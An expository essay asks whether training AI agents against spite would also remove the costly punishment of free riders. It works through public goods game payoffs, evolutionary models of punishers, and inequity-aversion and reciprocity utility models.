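# Losing norm-enforcing punishment when AI agents are trained against spite

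## The concern and its basic terms

Spite is the wish to harm others for its own sake. AI agents, which are systems that act on someone's behalf and deal with people and other agents, could acquire it in training, and developers may want to train it out of them. One objection comes from research on human cooperation. When people share work or resources, some can free ride, contributing little or nothing while still taking a share of what the others produce. Groups hold free riders in check partly because some members will punish them even at a loss to themselves. If that readiness to punish draws on the same hostility that a developer wants to remove, removing the hostility could leave an agent and the group it works in without a defence against free riders.

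The argument has four premises:

1. Cooperation often depends on someone punishing free riders at a cost.
2. The willingness to pay that cost may rest on a motive to harm the free rider.
3. Training an agent against spite may remove this motive, and the willingness to punish along with it.
4. The agent and its group then become exploitable, meaning that others can take advantage of them repeatedly at no cost to themselves.

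Premise 1 has the longest research record. Researchers have used evolutionary models to study when punishers can sustain cooperation in a population, and have run experiments comparing human groups with and without the option to punish. Laboratory results mostly support the premise, but field data support it less. *Punishment* (Raihani and Bshary, 2019) reviews both and points out that people outside the laboratory often decline to punish when they have the chance, and instead withhold help from the offender, keep their distance or expel him. Punishment rates in experiments may therefore be high partly because participants had few other options, and the premise is safest for groups whose members cannot easily leave or exclude anyone.

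The psychological evidence for premise 2 is mixed. In *The neural basis of altruistic punishment* (2004), people had their brains scanned while they chose a punishment for a partner who had abused their trust. Punishment that cut the partner's payoff activated the dorsal striatum, a region involved in processing rewards, more than symbolic punishment did. People seem to find effective punishment rewarding, but the reward could be pleasure in the harm or satisfaction at having upheld a norm. In *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment*, Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2017) found both altruistic and spiteful punishers among people who rejected unfair offers in the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Some of those who rejected unfair offers also paid to punish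 unfairness towards strangers, and they behaved generously in other games. Others did nothing about unfairness towards strangers and behaved selfishly in other games. On this evidence, premise 2 is true of some punishers and doubtful for others.

A direct test of premise 3 would train an agent against spite and then put it among free riders. Indirect evidence comes from studies of whether gentler people punish less, and from experiments in which language models, the systems behind chatbots and many AI agents, play punishment games. In *Outraged AI* (2025), a model observes one player dividing 30 points with another. The model can cut the divider's earnings to zero if it accepts a loss, which ranges from 0 to 9 of its own 10 points. The paper finds that models give emotion priority over cost. That would fit premise 3 if the emotion a model reports has much to do with what drives its choices,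 but this is far from certain for a system trained on human writing about unfairness.

Premise 4 also depends on the agent having no other protection. An agent that meets a free rider can stop contributing, which prevents further exploitation but also ends the cooperation. Simulations of learning agents show how groups fare in such conditions, and researchers who study institutions examine whether a common enforcer could punish on everyone's behalf.

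### The public goods game

Much of the evidence comes from a single laboratory game and its variants. In a public goods game each player keeps tokens or puts them in a shared pot, which the experimenter multiplies and splits equally among all the players, whether they contributed or not. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran it with students in 16 places around the world, and their version has convenient numbers. Four players receive 20 tokens each. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player, so a player who contributes *g* tokens ends the round with

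20 − *g* + 0.4 × (total contributions of all four players).

A player who contributes a token gets back 0.4, losing 0.6, while the group receives 1.6, a net gain of 0.6. Each player earns most by keeping everything, whatever the others do, but all four are better off if everyone contributes everything (32 tokens each) than if nobody contributes (20 each). A lone free rider among three full contributors earns the most, because he keeps his 20 tokens and collects 0.4 × 60 = 24 from the pot, for a total of 44, while the contributors get 24 each.

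The punishment stage comes after the players have seen one another's contributions. Each can then spend up to 10 tokens on any other player, and every token spent removes 3 from the target.

| What happens | Free rider | Punisher | Other contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute 20 | – | – | 32 |
| Nobody contributes | 20 | – | – |
| One player keeps his 20 tokens | 44 | – | 24 |
| One contributor then spends 5 tokens on him | 29 | 19 | 24 |
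| One contributor then spends 10 tokens on him | 14 | 14 | 24 |

Free riding pays 12 tokens more than contributing (44 against 32). Spending four tokens on punishment exactly cancels that advantage, and spending a fifth makes free riding less profitable than contributing. But a contributor who pays for all five ends with 19 tokens, less than she would have had if nobody had contributed. The other two contributors keep their 24 and also benefit if the free rider later behaves better. This makes them second-order free riders, meaning players who contribute but leave the cost of punishing to others.

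If the group meets only once, a player who cares only about her own tokens will never punish, because the contributions are already in and punishing would only cost her more. A selfish free rider can work this out in advance and need not fear punishment. The same reasoning applies to a game with a known number of rounds, working backwards from the last. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) tested this prediction and found it badly wrong. The game had the same group size, endowment and return from the pot, but punishment worked differently. Each point took a tenth of the target's earnings, and the price per point rose as a player assigned more of them. In groups that stayed together for ten rounds, the average contribution in the last round was 18.2 tokens with punishment and 3.2 without.

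Language models may not react as those students did. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares agents of several sizes with a human study in which the punishment stage raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens. Among the agents, the punishment stage lowered final-round contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. Punishment was not protecting cooperation in these groups, so they would have lost little if an agent had stopped punishing. The models had gone through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, and the comparison does not show whether they lost a human-like response to punishment during that training or never had one.

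### What counts as spite

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton argued for reducing spite in AI systems. The center's research includes destructive conflict between advanced AI systems. They define an agent as spiteful if it is "intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences", at least under some conditions. They are concerned because a spiteful agent values a rival's loss in itself, so it is less deterred by a fight that destroys resources on both sides and more attracted to a victory that leaves the rival with little. They also expect preferences to last longer than other features of an agent's behaviour, since agents will generally work to preserve what they value.

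Two parts of the definition matter for punishment. The word "intrinsically" restricts spite to harm that the agent wants as an end. Macé and colleagues therefore explicitly exclude instrumental punishment, which an agent chooses only for its effects, such as deterrence. The phrase about conditions broadens the definition, so an agent can be spiteful even if it wants to harm only members of some group, or only those it believes have done wrong. The retributive motive, the wish to see a wrongdoer harmed whether or not the harm changes anyone's behaviour, therefore counts as spite even in an agent that is friendly to everyone who keeps the rules.

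The post proposes that agents should still sometimes punish uncooperative behaviour, but to deter it and never to harm the transgressor for its own sake. It accepts that less spiteful agents might be easier to exploit, but says this probably would not outweigh the benefit. Premise 3 is thus that training aimed at a motive may, as a side effect, remove a kind of behaviour the developer wanted to keep.

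Other researchers define spite by its outcome. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* describes spiteful actions as those that leave both individuals in an interaction worse off overall. Each definition can cover cases that the other excludes. The contributor who spends 5 tokens to take 15 from a free rider she will never meet again makes both of them poorer, so she acts spitefully by the outcome definition whatever her reasons. In *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, Kimbrough and Reiss (2012) let people harm anonymous others who could not notice it, without losing anything themselves. Most participants either did no harm at all or did as much as the rules allowed. Because those who did harm lost nothing, their actions do not meet the outcome definition. But if they wanted the harm for its own sake, it was spite in the Center's sense, even though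 no norm had been broken.

### One act under two descriptions

Economists have a kinder name, altruistic punishment, for what the contributor does by spending 5 tokens to punish a stranger. In *The nature of human altruism*, Fehr and Fischbacher use the term for paying to sanction a norm violation without material gain. They define altruism by behaviour, as a costly act that brings economic benefits to others, and set psychological definitions aside. Such punishment can benefit others. In their ultimatum game, proposers met a new responder in each of ten rounds, and those who had just had an offer rejected raised their next one by 7 percent of the sum at stake. The higher offer went to a new responder, while the one who had rejected the low offer got nothing.

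Applying the Center's definition requires knowing why the responder rejected the offer, or why the contributor spent her 5 tokens. If the contributor wanted the free rider to treat his next group better, she punished him instrumentally, for other people's sake, and not out of spite. If she was angry and wanted him to lose money, she was spiteful. In both cases she pays 5 tokens, he loses 15, and his next group benefits. An act can be both altruistic and spiteful, because "altruistic" describes what it does for others and "spiteful" describes what the punisher wanted.

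A developer might mistakenly read "altruistic punishment" as the name of a benevolent motive and conclude that training against spite would not affect it. Another mistake would be to treat any punishment without material gain as a sign of spite and penalise it in training, which would also teach the agent not to punish for the good of others. Biological definitions of punishment do not resolve the problem. On a classic definition by Clutton-Brock and Parker, which Raihani and Bshary report, the punisher loses at first but benefits later because the target cooperates with her more. That definition excludes sanctioning a stranger in a game the two play only once. Raihani and Bshary themselves describe punishment more broadly, as accepting a loss to harm others, which leaves the motive unspecified.

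The target of a punishment is separate from its motive. Norm-enforcing punishment is costly punishment aimed at those who break a cooperative norm. Herrmann and colleagues call punishment antisocial when the target contributed at least as much as the punisher. This definition relies on contributions, which an experimenter can observe, but it has some odd results. For example, if two players both contribute nothing and one punishes the other, the punishment counts as antisocial. It also matters whether the target is compared with the punisher or with the group average. If the average is 10 tokens and a player who gave 20 punishes one who gave 15, the target gave less than the punisher but more than the average.

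Antisocial punishment doesn't point to a single motive either. Fehr and Gächter asked their participants afterwards why anyone had punished people who gave more than the average. The answers included mistakes, a wish to come out ahead of the others, revenge for earlier punishment that the player blamed on the cooperators, and what they call "spiteful revenge", in which free riders punish cooperators because they expect to be punished themselves. A player who wants to come out ahead may not care about the target's suffering for its own sake, while one who punishes only free riders, and so seems to be enforcing the norm, may be doing it purely to hurt them.

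The usual price of punishment, 1 token to remove 3, adds to the confusion because punishing at that rate deters, pays back an injury and narrows the gap in earnings all at once. The contributor who spends 10 tokens punishing the free rider, for example, leaves both of them with 14. In *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026) tried to separate these purposes using six one-shot games with 2,010 people in Britain and the United States. In each game another player either stole money or did nothing, and participants could pay to reduce that player's earnings. The games differed in ways that should affect some motives but not others. In one, a computer decided whether the theft took place, so there was no point in deterring the thief. In another, punishment cost the punisher as much as it took from the target, so it could not narrow the gap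 between them.

About 43 percent of the participants never punished anyone. Some 13 percent punished exactly as someone would who wanted to remove inequality, either in general or only when they were behind. Only 50 people, 2.5 percent, exactly matched deterrence, norm enforcement or revenge. These counts are rough, since four in ten participants fitted no pattern precisely, and a statistical model that allowed for occasional errors placed norm enforcement higher. People also have little reason to punish for deterrence in games played only once. Still, the common wish to level earnings does not fit neatly under either retribution or deterrence. Someone with that wish wants the free rider to have less because equality requires it, and may not care about making him suffer or about what he does next. Whether training against spite would also remove that motive depends on how the developer defines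 spite, and the Center's definition does not settle the question.

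## Why groups need punishers and why punishers tend to disappear

Punishment benefits a group only if it changes what free riders do, whatever the punishers' motives. In the four-player game, a player gains 12 tokens by free riding, regardless of what the others do. Deterring a player who cares only about his earnings therefore takes 5 tokens of punishment, which reduce his earnings by 15.

A contributor could also respond to a free rider by withdrawing her own contribution. Between two people this works well, because it hurts only the one who misbehaved. In a group of four, her withdrawal cuts the free rider's earnings from 44 to 36, but it also cuts the other two contributors' earnings from 24 to 16, while her own rise from 24 to 36. The other two then have reason to withdraw as well, and if they do, everyone ends with 20. According to *When Punishment Pays*, punishment matters in larger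 groups because it can target the offender alone, while withdrawal hurts every other member, including those who cooperated.

However, a contributor who spends the 5 tokens on punishment alone ends up with fewer tokens than the two who spend nothing. Each of the three wants the free rider deterred but would prefer that one of the others do the punishing. This is called the second-order free-rider problem.

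The problem gets worse as the number of free riders grows. With two, a contributor receives 16 tokens from the pot and would have to spend 10 to deter both by herself. With three, she receives 8 and would have to spend 15 to deter them all.

### When self-interest is enough

Punishment can pay for itself if the group stays together. Suppose the free rider contributes from the next round on. The punisher then earns 32 tokens a round instead of 24, so her 5 tokens bring back 8 in every later round, and a single further round is enough for a profit. If the group continues after each round with probability *w*, it can expect *w*/(1 − *w*) further rounds, and she gains on average when

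8*w*/(1 − *w*) > 5,

that is, when *w* is above 5/13, or about 0.38. She needs no ill will towards the free rider for this. An agent that punishes purely for the effects would do the same.

A lone punisher gains less in a larger group. With 40 players instead of four, and the pot still multiplied by 1.6, a reformed free rider brings each member only 0.8 tokens a round instead of 8. He also saves more by keeping his 20 tokens, 19.2 instead of 12, so she must spend 7 tokens to deter him and needs nine further rounds to recover them. Even in the group of four, where punishing leaves her better off than if nobody had done it, she would do better if someone else punished. The other contributors collect the same 8 tokens and stay 5 ahead of her because they left the job to her.

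She gets nothing back for punishing among strangers who will not meet again, or in a round that everyone knows is the last. A free rider who understands this can ignore any threat she makes. But if he believes that she would spend the 5 tokens regardless, he does better to contribute, and she earns 32 instead of 24 without having to pay to punish him. A disposition to punish at a loss can therefore be profitable, provided that others know about it before they decide. The argument for a built-in punitive motive is that it acts as a commitment, because a person whose anger overrides the cost can make a threat that would be empty coming from someone who weighs the cost afresh each time.

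The argument depends heavily on people being able to recognize punishers. If they can't, free riders respond to how likely the average person is to punish, and the real punishers take losses to maintain a deterrent that protects everyone. If people judge by outward signs, someone who looks angry but never punishes does even better. A punisher who ignores her own losses will also keep punishing when the target made an honest mistake, or when he is just as stubborn as she is and retaliates.

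The disposition to punish doesn't have to be a wish to harm. Expecting to lose 15 tokens deters the free rider, and he would expect the same loss from someone who had promised to punish and always kept her promises, or from an AI agent that followed a fixed rule. The commitment argument rules out an agent that reconsiders the rule whenever applying it would lose it more than it gains. An agent that punishes instrumentally can be exploited in a last round if it chooses each act for that act's effects, but not if it chooses a policy for the policy's effects and keeps to it.

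### Why selection works against punishers

Players in evolutionary models usually don't reason this way. Each has a strategy, such as contributing and punishing, and strategies that earn more spread, either because their holders have more offspring or because other players imitate them. The models don't include motives, so a "punisher" might be spiteful or high-minded.

Sigmund's *Punish or perish?* describes two difficulties for punishers. First, they cannot get started, because a few punishers among many free riders have to punish almost everyone they meet and soon die out. Second, they cannot easily keep a majority once they have one. Free riders do badly against them, but contributors who never punish earn exactly as much as punishers when there is nobody to punish, so the number of non-punishers can grow by chance. Whenever a free rider does appear, the non-punishers earn more than the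 punishers. Their share rises until too few punishers remain to hold free riders off, and the free riders then displace both kinds of contributor.

Punishing those who fail to punish raises the same problem one level up. A player who punishes free riders but not non-punishers keeps more of her payoff than one who punishes both, and while offences are rare, nothing reveals that she does this. Sigmund adds that experiments had not found people punishing non-punishers.

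A developer who trains or selects AI agents by what they earn applies the same pressure as natural selection. Such agents could lose the readiness to punish even without training against spite, because the punishers among them finish 5 tokens behind.

### Models in which punishers persist

A punisher can benefit when a free rider she punishes starts contributing. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) summarises a 1992 model by Boyd and Richerson that includes this benefit. If a punisher gains less from it than she loses by punishing, selection removes both punishers and contributors. If she gains more, as in the lasting four-player group, punishers do well while they are rare, because each then has free riders to reform. Once punishers are common, contributors who do not punish can benefit from their efforts and increase. Free riders can easily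 exploit these contributors, so they increase too, and the population settles into a mixture of all three types. Henrich and Boyd (2001), citing the same work, note that punishment cannot rise above a modest frequency this way.

Boyd and Richerson also built a version in which punishers punish non-punishers too. That makes punishment stable, but it can stabilise any behaviour, useful or not, because the penalty for deviating holds the behaviour in place.

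Krasnow and colleagues relaxed some of the first version's assumptions in computer simulations. Their agents punish with a probability that can evolve anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, so no single agent has to punish every offence. A punished free rider recognises its punisher and contributes from then on when that agent is present. Agents stay in one group for life in some runs and move between groups in others, where they keep meeting free riders they have not yet punished. Over 10,000 generations, in groups of 5 to 25, punishment and cooperation evolved easily through individual advantage alone. But agents could not punish contributors, so the simulations leave out one of the main threats to cooperation.

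A second set of models concerns punishers who never recover their costs. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) addresses why people punish even in one-shot interactions. The explanation relies on punishing costing less as free riders become rarer, while the cost of contributing stays the same. In the four-player game, a contributor gives up 12 tokens compared with free riding. A punisher gives up 5 tokens compared with other contributors for each free rider she punishes. If each of the other three players fails to contribute once in 100 rounds, she spends on average only 0.15 tokens a round. Where punishers are common, free riding is rare, so selection against punishers within the group is weak. Competition between groups can outweigh it, because groups that have kept their punishers also keep cooperating. The explanation requires that groups differ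 and compete, and that punishers are already common somewhere.

In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (2010), Boyd, Gintis and Bowles drop the assumption that punishers act independently. They start from the observation that people often punish free riders together when doing so is cost-effective. If all three contributors split the 5-token cost of punishment in the example, each pays 1.67 tokens and gains five times that amount in the first round after the free rider reforms. A punisher who waits until enough others will join her also avoids the heavy cost of acting alone among free riders.

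#### Withholding help

A punisher can punish without losing anything if she does it by refusing help she would otherwise have given. *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2004) models groups of *n* people who go through two stages. In the first, each person decides whether to contribute to a common project at a net personal cost *C*. The second is a series of periods. In each period, one randomly chosen member is in need, and each of the others can give him a benefit *b* at a personal cost *c*. After each period, another follows with probability *w*. Everyone knows what everyone else has done.

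Players follow one of three strategies. Defectors neither contribute to the project nor help others. Cooperators contribute and try to help anyone in need. Shunners also contribute, but try to help only players in good standing. A player who fails to contribute loses good standing for life, and one who fails to help a deserving player loses it until she next helps someone. With probability *e*, a player who means to help accidentally fails.

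Defectors cannot invade a population of Shunners if

((*n* − 1)/*n*) × ((1 − *e*)/(1 − *w*)) × (*b* − *c*) × (1 − *we*) > *C*.

The left side is what a member in good standing can expect to gain from mutual help over the whole series. In one of the paper's examples, with 100 members, 20 periods on average, a benefit of 2, a cost of 1 and a 5 percent error rate, it comes to about 17.9, well above the project's cost of 5. Cooperators cannot invade either, because they bear the cost of helping people in bad standing and Shunners do not. Accidents create this advantage for Shunners. In models of costly punishment, accidents put punishers at a disadvantage, because punishers have to keep bearing the cost of punishing someone.

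An agent trained against spite could shun in this way without wanting to harm anyone and without accepting a loss, which weakens the case that such an agent must be exploitable. But a population of Defectors is also stable, so there must be enough Shunners to begin with. Shunners also cannot become established among people who already help one another but ignore the project, because these people see a Shunner refuse someone they consider deserving and stop helping her. And because the condition for shunning to be stable does not include the project's benefit to the group, shunning can sustain harmful norms as readily as useful ones.

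Fowler (2005), in *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, objected that the model leaves out players who contribute to the project and then fail to help. In a simplified version, he found that cooperation breaks down when these players are included. The standing rule should offer some protection, since players who refuse to help a deserving person can expect to be refused help themselves, but that depends on everyone knowing who refused whom and why.

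#### The freedom to stay out

Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007), in *Via Freedom to Coercion*, asked how punishers could become established when they start out rare. In their main example, five members of a population of 100 at a time can enter a joint venture or decline and take a safe income of 1. Those who join either contribute 1 unit or free ride, and the contributions are tripled and shared among everyone who joined. Each punisher then pays 0.3 for every free rider they fine, and each fine is 1. Compared with the safe income of 1, joiners get nothing if they all free ride and 2 each if they all contribute. Players tend to imitate those who earn more and occasionally try a strategy at random.

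The table gives the share of time that the population consists almost entirely of one type, when such random trials are very rare.

| Rules | Punishers | Other contributors | Free riders | Abstainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining is voluntary | 72% | 14% | 5% | 9% |
| Joining is compulsory | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |
| Voluntary, without punishment | – | 39% | 13% | 48% |
| Voluntary, punishers also fine abstainers | 40% | 24% | 8% | 28% |

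Abstainers help punishers by reducing the number of free riders. When free riders dominate, staying out earns more than joining, so most players stay out. The few who still join play in small groups. In a group of two, each contributed unit returns 1.5 to the person who gave it, so even selfish players gain by contributing. Contributors spread, groups grow, free riding becomes profitable again and the cycle repeats. When free riders are scarce, punishers give up almost nothing by punishing, and they can enter by chance and take over. It makes little difference whether they also punish non-punishers, because the types involved are seldom present together.

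The result holds only for joint ventures that meet three conditions. The group must be able to keep abstainers from sharing the benefit, which is possible with the spoils of a hunt but not with the defence of a village. Staying out must be better than joining a group of free riders. And two people must be able to produce as much per head as a large group, which is untrue of irrigation works or warfare. Hauert and colleagues find that punishers do not establish themselves in groups whose members cannot leave, which is where punishment seemed most necessary. If AI agents must work in such a group, a designer may have to add the punishers.

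### Antisocial and spiteful punishers

Most of these models let only contributors punish. Salahshour (2021), in *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations*, points out that nothing justifies this restriction, and that in many of them cooperation fails once free riders can punish contributors. Contributors gain an advantage by fining free riders, but lose it when free riders fine them too. Cooperation still survives in some populations, including those where players interact mainly with neighbours and those where reputations are known.

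Salahshour's model uses pool punishment, in which members fund the punishing in advance. Contributors can pay into a pool that fines free riders, and free riders can pay into one that fines contributors. Norm enforcers take over when both the joint venture and the punishment pool give a high return on what members put in. Antisocial punishers win when punishment is effective but the venture returns little, or when paying into the pool costs very little. Making punishment inexpensive and effective therefore does not by itself ensure that norm enforcers win.

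*Emergence of responsible sanctions without second order free riders, antisocial punishment or spite* (Hilbe and Traulsen, 2012) explains punishment through reputation. Players in its model may punish free riders, contributors, everyone or nobody. When interactions are not anonymous, punishment evolves even if punishers are rare at first, and players punish only those who fail to cooperate. In the model, punishing free riders serves the punisher's own interest because it warns future partners, whereas someone known to punish everybody gives partners no reason to cooperate. This is the commitment argument again, with the recognition it requires built into the model. It gives developers some reason to hope that agents that can identify one another will be able to keep sanctions without spite.

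*The evolution of fairness through spite* (Forber and Smead, 2014) describes a case where acts that harm both the actor and the target can spread rather than disappear, even though they bring the actor no direct benefit. In its model of the ultimatum game, players meet others unlike themselves more often than chance would produce, so the harm falls mostly on rival strategies. Fair offers become more likely to evolve alongside spite, because low offers do badly against players who reject them. Removing spite from such a population could therefore remove part of the advantage of fair offers. However, the result depends on this unusual pattern of meetings, and responders who reject low offers for other reasons might support fairness equally well.

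### How many punishers a group can lose

Whether punishment deters free riding in the four-player group depends on how much each punisher will spend. A potential free rider compares the 32 tokens he would earn by contributing with what he would have left after any punishment from the other three members.

| Other members who punish | Free rider's earnings if each spends 2 tokens | Free rider's earnings if each spends 3 tokens |
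|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26 | 17 |
| 2 | 32 | 26 |
| 1 | 38 | 35 |
| 0 | 44 | 44 |

If each punisher will spend 2 tokens, the group needs all three, because with only two the free rider earns the same whether or not he contributes. If each will spend 3, the group can lose one punisher, and if each will spend 5, it can lose two.

The same calculation works for strangers who meet in random groups of four. Let *q* be the share of the population who would each spend 5 tokens to punish any free rider. A free rider with three partners loses 45*q* tokens on average, so if he cares only about his average earnings, free riding stops paying when *q* is above 12/45, or about 27 percent. If punishers hold back once one of them has acted, his expected loss falls to 15 × (1 − (1 − *q*)³), and *q* must be above about 42 percent.

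Above that share, everyone contributes and nobody punishes, so a population with 90 percent punishers looks just like one with 50 percent. If the share falls below that level, free riding becomes the better choice for every selfish player at once. Evolutionary models often have a similar tipping point, and it remains when an institution does the punishing. In *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma* (2024), large enough fines keep free riders out only if there are enough contributors to begin with. Cooperation in real groups would probably decline less abruptly, because people differ in how tempted they are to free ride, misjudge the risk of punishment and can contribute part of their tokens.

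Restoring cooperation also takes more punishment than maintaining it. In a group of four, one player willing to spend 5 tokens on punishment can deter the first free rider, but 5 tokens are not enough to deter the other three once they have all stopped contributing. Cooperation may therefore not return even if the group regains as many punishers as were once enough to maintain it.

AI agents could lose their punishers suddenly. Punishers dwindle over many generations in the evolutionary models, whereas agents that run on copies of one model would all change together when its developer retrained it. Tests in a group that was already cooperating might not reveal the change, because there would be nobody to punish.

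## Spite and norm enforcement in formal models of preference

Evolutionary models show when punishers survive, but not what motivates them. A developer needs to know their motives because training that removes one may leave another untouched. Economists describe motives with a utility function, a formula that scores each outcome for a person based on her own payoff and other people's. Its parameters measure how much she cares about particular features of the outcome.

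In such a model, spite and norm enforcement are separable if some parameter values produce an agent that never pays to harm an innocent person but still pays to punish a free rider. If no such values exist, training that stops the harm must also stop the punishment. Whether an agent pays depends on the price, which in the four-player game is 1 token for every 3 tokens removed from another player.

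### Envy as the motive for enforcement

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, explain punishment without mentioning norms at all. They assume that some people dislike unequal payoffs, especially when they are the ones with less. In a group of *n* players, player *i* with payoff *xᵢ* has the utility

*Uᵢ* = *xᵢ* − (αᵢ/(*n* − 1)) × Σ max(*xⱼ* − *xᵢ*, 0) − (βᵢ/(*n* − 1)) × Σ max(*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*, 0).

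The first sum adds up how far each richer player is ahead of her, and the second adds up how far each poorer player is behind her. So α measures how much she dislikes being behind, which is close to envy, and β measures how much she dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no greater than α.

With only two players, a player who is behind will pay 1 token to reduce the other's payoff if the reduction is more than (1 + α)/α tokens. If 1 token buys a reduction of 3, she pays when her α is above 0.5.

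Larger groups are more complicated because she also compares herself with the other contributors. Fehr and Schmidt work out when a threat to punish is credible, meaning that the punishers would still want to carry it out once somebody has free ridden. They suppose that *m* of the *n* players are enforcers and that the rest care only about their own payoffs. An enforcer must first be willing to contribute when everyone else does, which in the four-player game takes a β of at least 0.6. If removing one token from the free rider costs her *c*, she will then punish him when

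*c* < α / [(*n* − 1)(1 + α) − (*m* − 1)(α + β)].

In the four-player game, *c* is one third. The enforcers share the punishment equally and stop when the free rider has no more than they do.

| Enforcers | Tokens each one spends | What they and the free rider end with | α needed if β is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 14 | no value is enough |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | above 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 21.5 | above 0.9 |

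All three punishments would deter a selfish free rider, who could have had 32 tokens by contributing. But a lone enforcer never carries out her punishment. Each token she spends narrows her gap with the free rider by 2 but puts her 1 further behind each of the other two contributors, who don't punish. Her total shortfall relative to the others stays the same, so she loses a token without reducing her envy, however strong it is.

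With three enforcers, there are no such people. If one enforcer spent a token less than the other two, she would keep that token, but the free rider would be 2 tokens ahead of her and she would be 1 ahead of each of the other enforcers. She prefers to pay her share if α + β is above 1.5. If α is 0, no enforcer punishes at any price, so the free rider faces no threat of punishment.

Changing a single member can end the punishment. Suppose three enforcers, each with an α of 1 and a β of 0.6, together deter a selfish fourth player from free-riding. A developer then retrains one enforcer, lowering its α to 0. That agent still contributes, but the other two would now need an α above 2.4 to keep punishing, so they stop even though nobody has retrained them.

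Training aimed only at unprovoked harm would also remove norm-enforcing punishment, because the formula includes the players' payoffs but not how they got them. Suppose that everyone contributes and one player wins another 20 tokens in a lottery. The three enforcers would take 22.5 tokens from him, the same amount they would take from a free rider. To stop an agent from paying 1 token to remove 3 from a richer stranger when the two are alone, training has to bring α down to 0.5 or lower. But three enforcers will punish only if α + β is above 1.5, which requires α to be above 0.5 because β is below 1. With two enforcers, the sum has to be even higher. No values satisfy both requirements, at this price or any other, so envy and enforcement are inseparable in this model.

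The wish to be ahead of others would instead be a negative β, which Fehr and Schmidt leave out of the formula although they believe that some people have it. They find that these people have almost no influence on outcomes in the games they study, and a developer could remove this form of spite without weakening the punishment of free riders. For the same reason, the model does not easily explain antisocial punishment. A free rider who spends 1 token to punish a contributor extends his lead over her by 2 but loses 1 of his lead over each of the others, so his total lead does not change.

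Fehr and Schmidt assume, based on the results of ultimatum games, that 30 percent of people have an α of 0, 30 percent have 0.5, 30 percent have 1 and 10 percent have 4. They give everyone in the last two groups a β of 0.6. In the early punishment experiment by Fehr and Gächter that they try to explain, spending 1 token usually removed 5 from the punished player. Enforcement then requires one player with an α of 4 or two with an α of 1, and 61 percent of randomly formed groups of four have them. If 1 token removes only 3, enforcement requires two players with an α of 4 or three with at least 1. The same calculation gives about 20 percent of groups, so enforcement that depends on envy is fragile even before anyone trains agents against it.

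α may stand for more than envy, which gives the developer a way out. Fehr and Schmidt point out that someone who wants to punish bad intentions will often behave as if she disliked being behind, because bad intentions usually show in unequal payoffs. They cite an ultimatum experiment by Blount in which a random device made some of the offers. Some responders rejected unequal offers even from the device, but responders demanded more when a proposer had chosen the offer. If α were only a dislike of being behind, it should have been the same in both conditions.

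### Reciprocity

Models of reciprocity explicitly represent how people respond to others' conduct. Rabin's *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (1993) assumes that people like to help those who help them and hurt those who hurt them. In this model, a person judges kindness by the intention behind an act, so her utility depends on her beliefs as well as on payoffs. This dependence on beliefs makes the model hard to use, and the model covers only two players. Charness and Rabin's *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002) uses a simpler formula, in which a person puts some weight on the other player's payoff and lowers that weight if the other player has misbehaved.

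A stripped-down version is enough to show what happens in training. An agent maximises its own payoff plus *w* times the other player's payoff, where

*w* = *k* + *r*.

Here *k* is the agent's baseline kindness, which applies to everyone. The response *r* is 0 for people who have behaved well and negative for those who have not. Spending 1 token to remove 3 is worthwhile if −3*w* is greater than 1, so *w* must be below −1/3.

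Spite and norm enforcement can vary separately in this model. At this price, the agent leaves innocent people alone if *k* is −1/3 or higher, and it punishes a free rider if *k* + *r* is below −1/3. A sufficiently negative *r* meets the second condition whatever the value of *k*. In training examples where the other player is innocent, the agent's choices depend only on *k*, so penalising unprovoked harm gives it no reason to change *r*.

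However, training against harm may also make the agent kinder in general, which raises its baseline and makes it less willing to punish. Suppose that *r* is −0.6 for a free rider, and that each token the agent spends on punishment takes 3 from him. With a baseline of 0.1, the agent's weight on his payoff is −0.5, so his loss is worth 1.5 to the agent. This is more than the 1 token it spends, so it punishes. With a baseline of 0.3, the weight is −0.3, the same loss is worth only 0.9, and the agent doesn't punish. Its response to free riding, *r*, is the same in both cases, but the higher baseline offsets more of it. The agent punishes only if its baseline is below about 0.27.

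The developer could compensate by strengthening the response to −0.64, or the group could make punishment more effective. If 1 token removed 4, an agent with a weight of −0.3 would resume punishing, since the free rider's loss would be worth 1.2 tokens to it, more than the 1 it spends. The drawback of strengthening the response is that, in this formula, each token spent on punishment is worth as much to the agent as the last, so an agent that punishes at all spends as many as the rules allow. In the four-player game that is 10 tokens, twice what deterrence requires.

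The definition of spite matters even more. An agent with a weight of −0.5 on a free rider's payoff wants him to lose tokens whether or not he behaves better afterwards, which is spite under the Center's definition. A developer who trained against everything that definition covers would have to raise *k* + *r* to 0 for free riders as well, and the agent would then never pay to punish them. The developer can separate the two motives only by leaving the retributive one in place.

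The agent also needs a standard of misbehaviour. Charness and Rabin count a player as misbehaving if he pursues his own interest at the expense of the total payoff and of those who have least. They describe an early version of Falk and Fischbacher's model in which people resent someone who refuses to share when he is ahead, but are less bothered by someone who refuses to fall behind. By that standard, a player who contributes nothing because he expects nothing from the others offends much less than one who exploits three contributors, although neither contributes anything.

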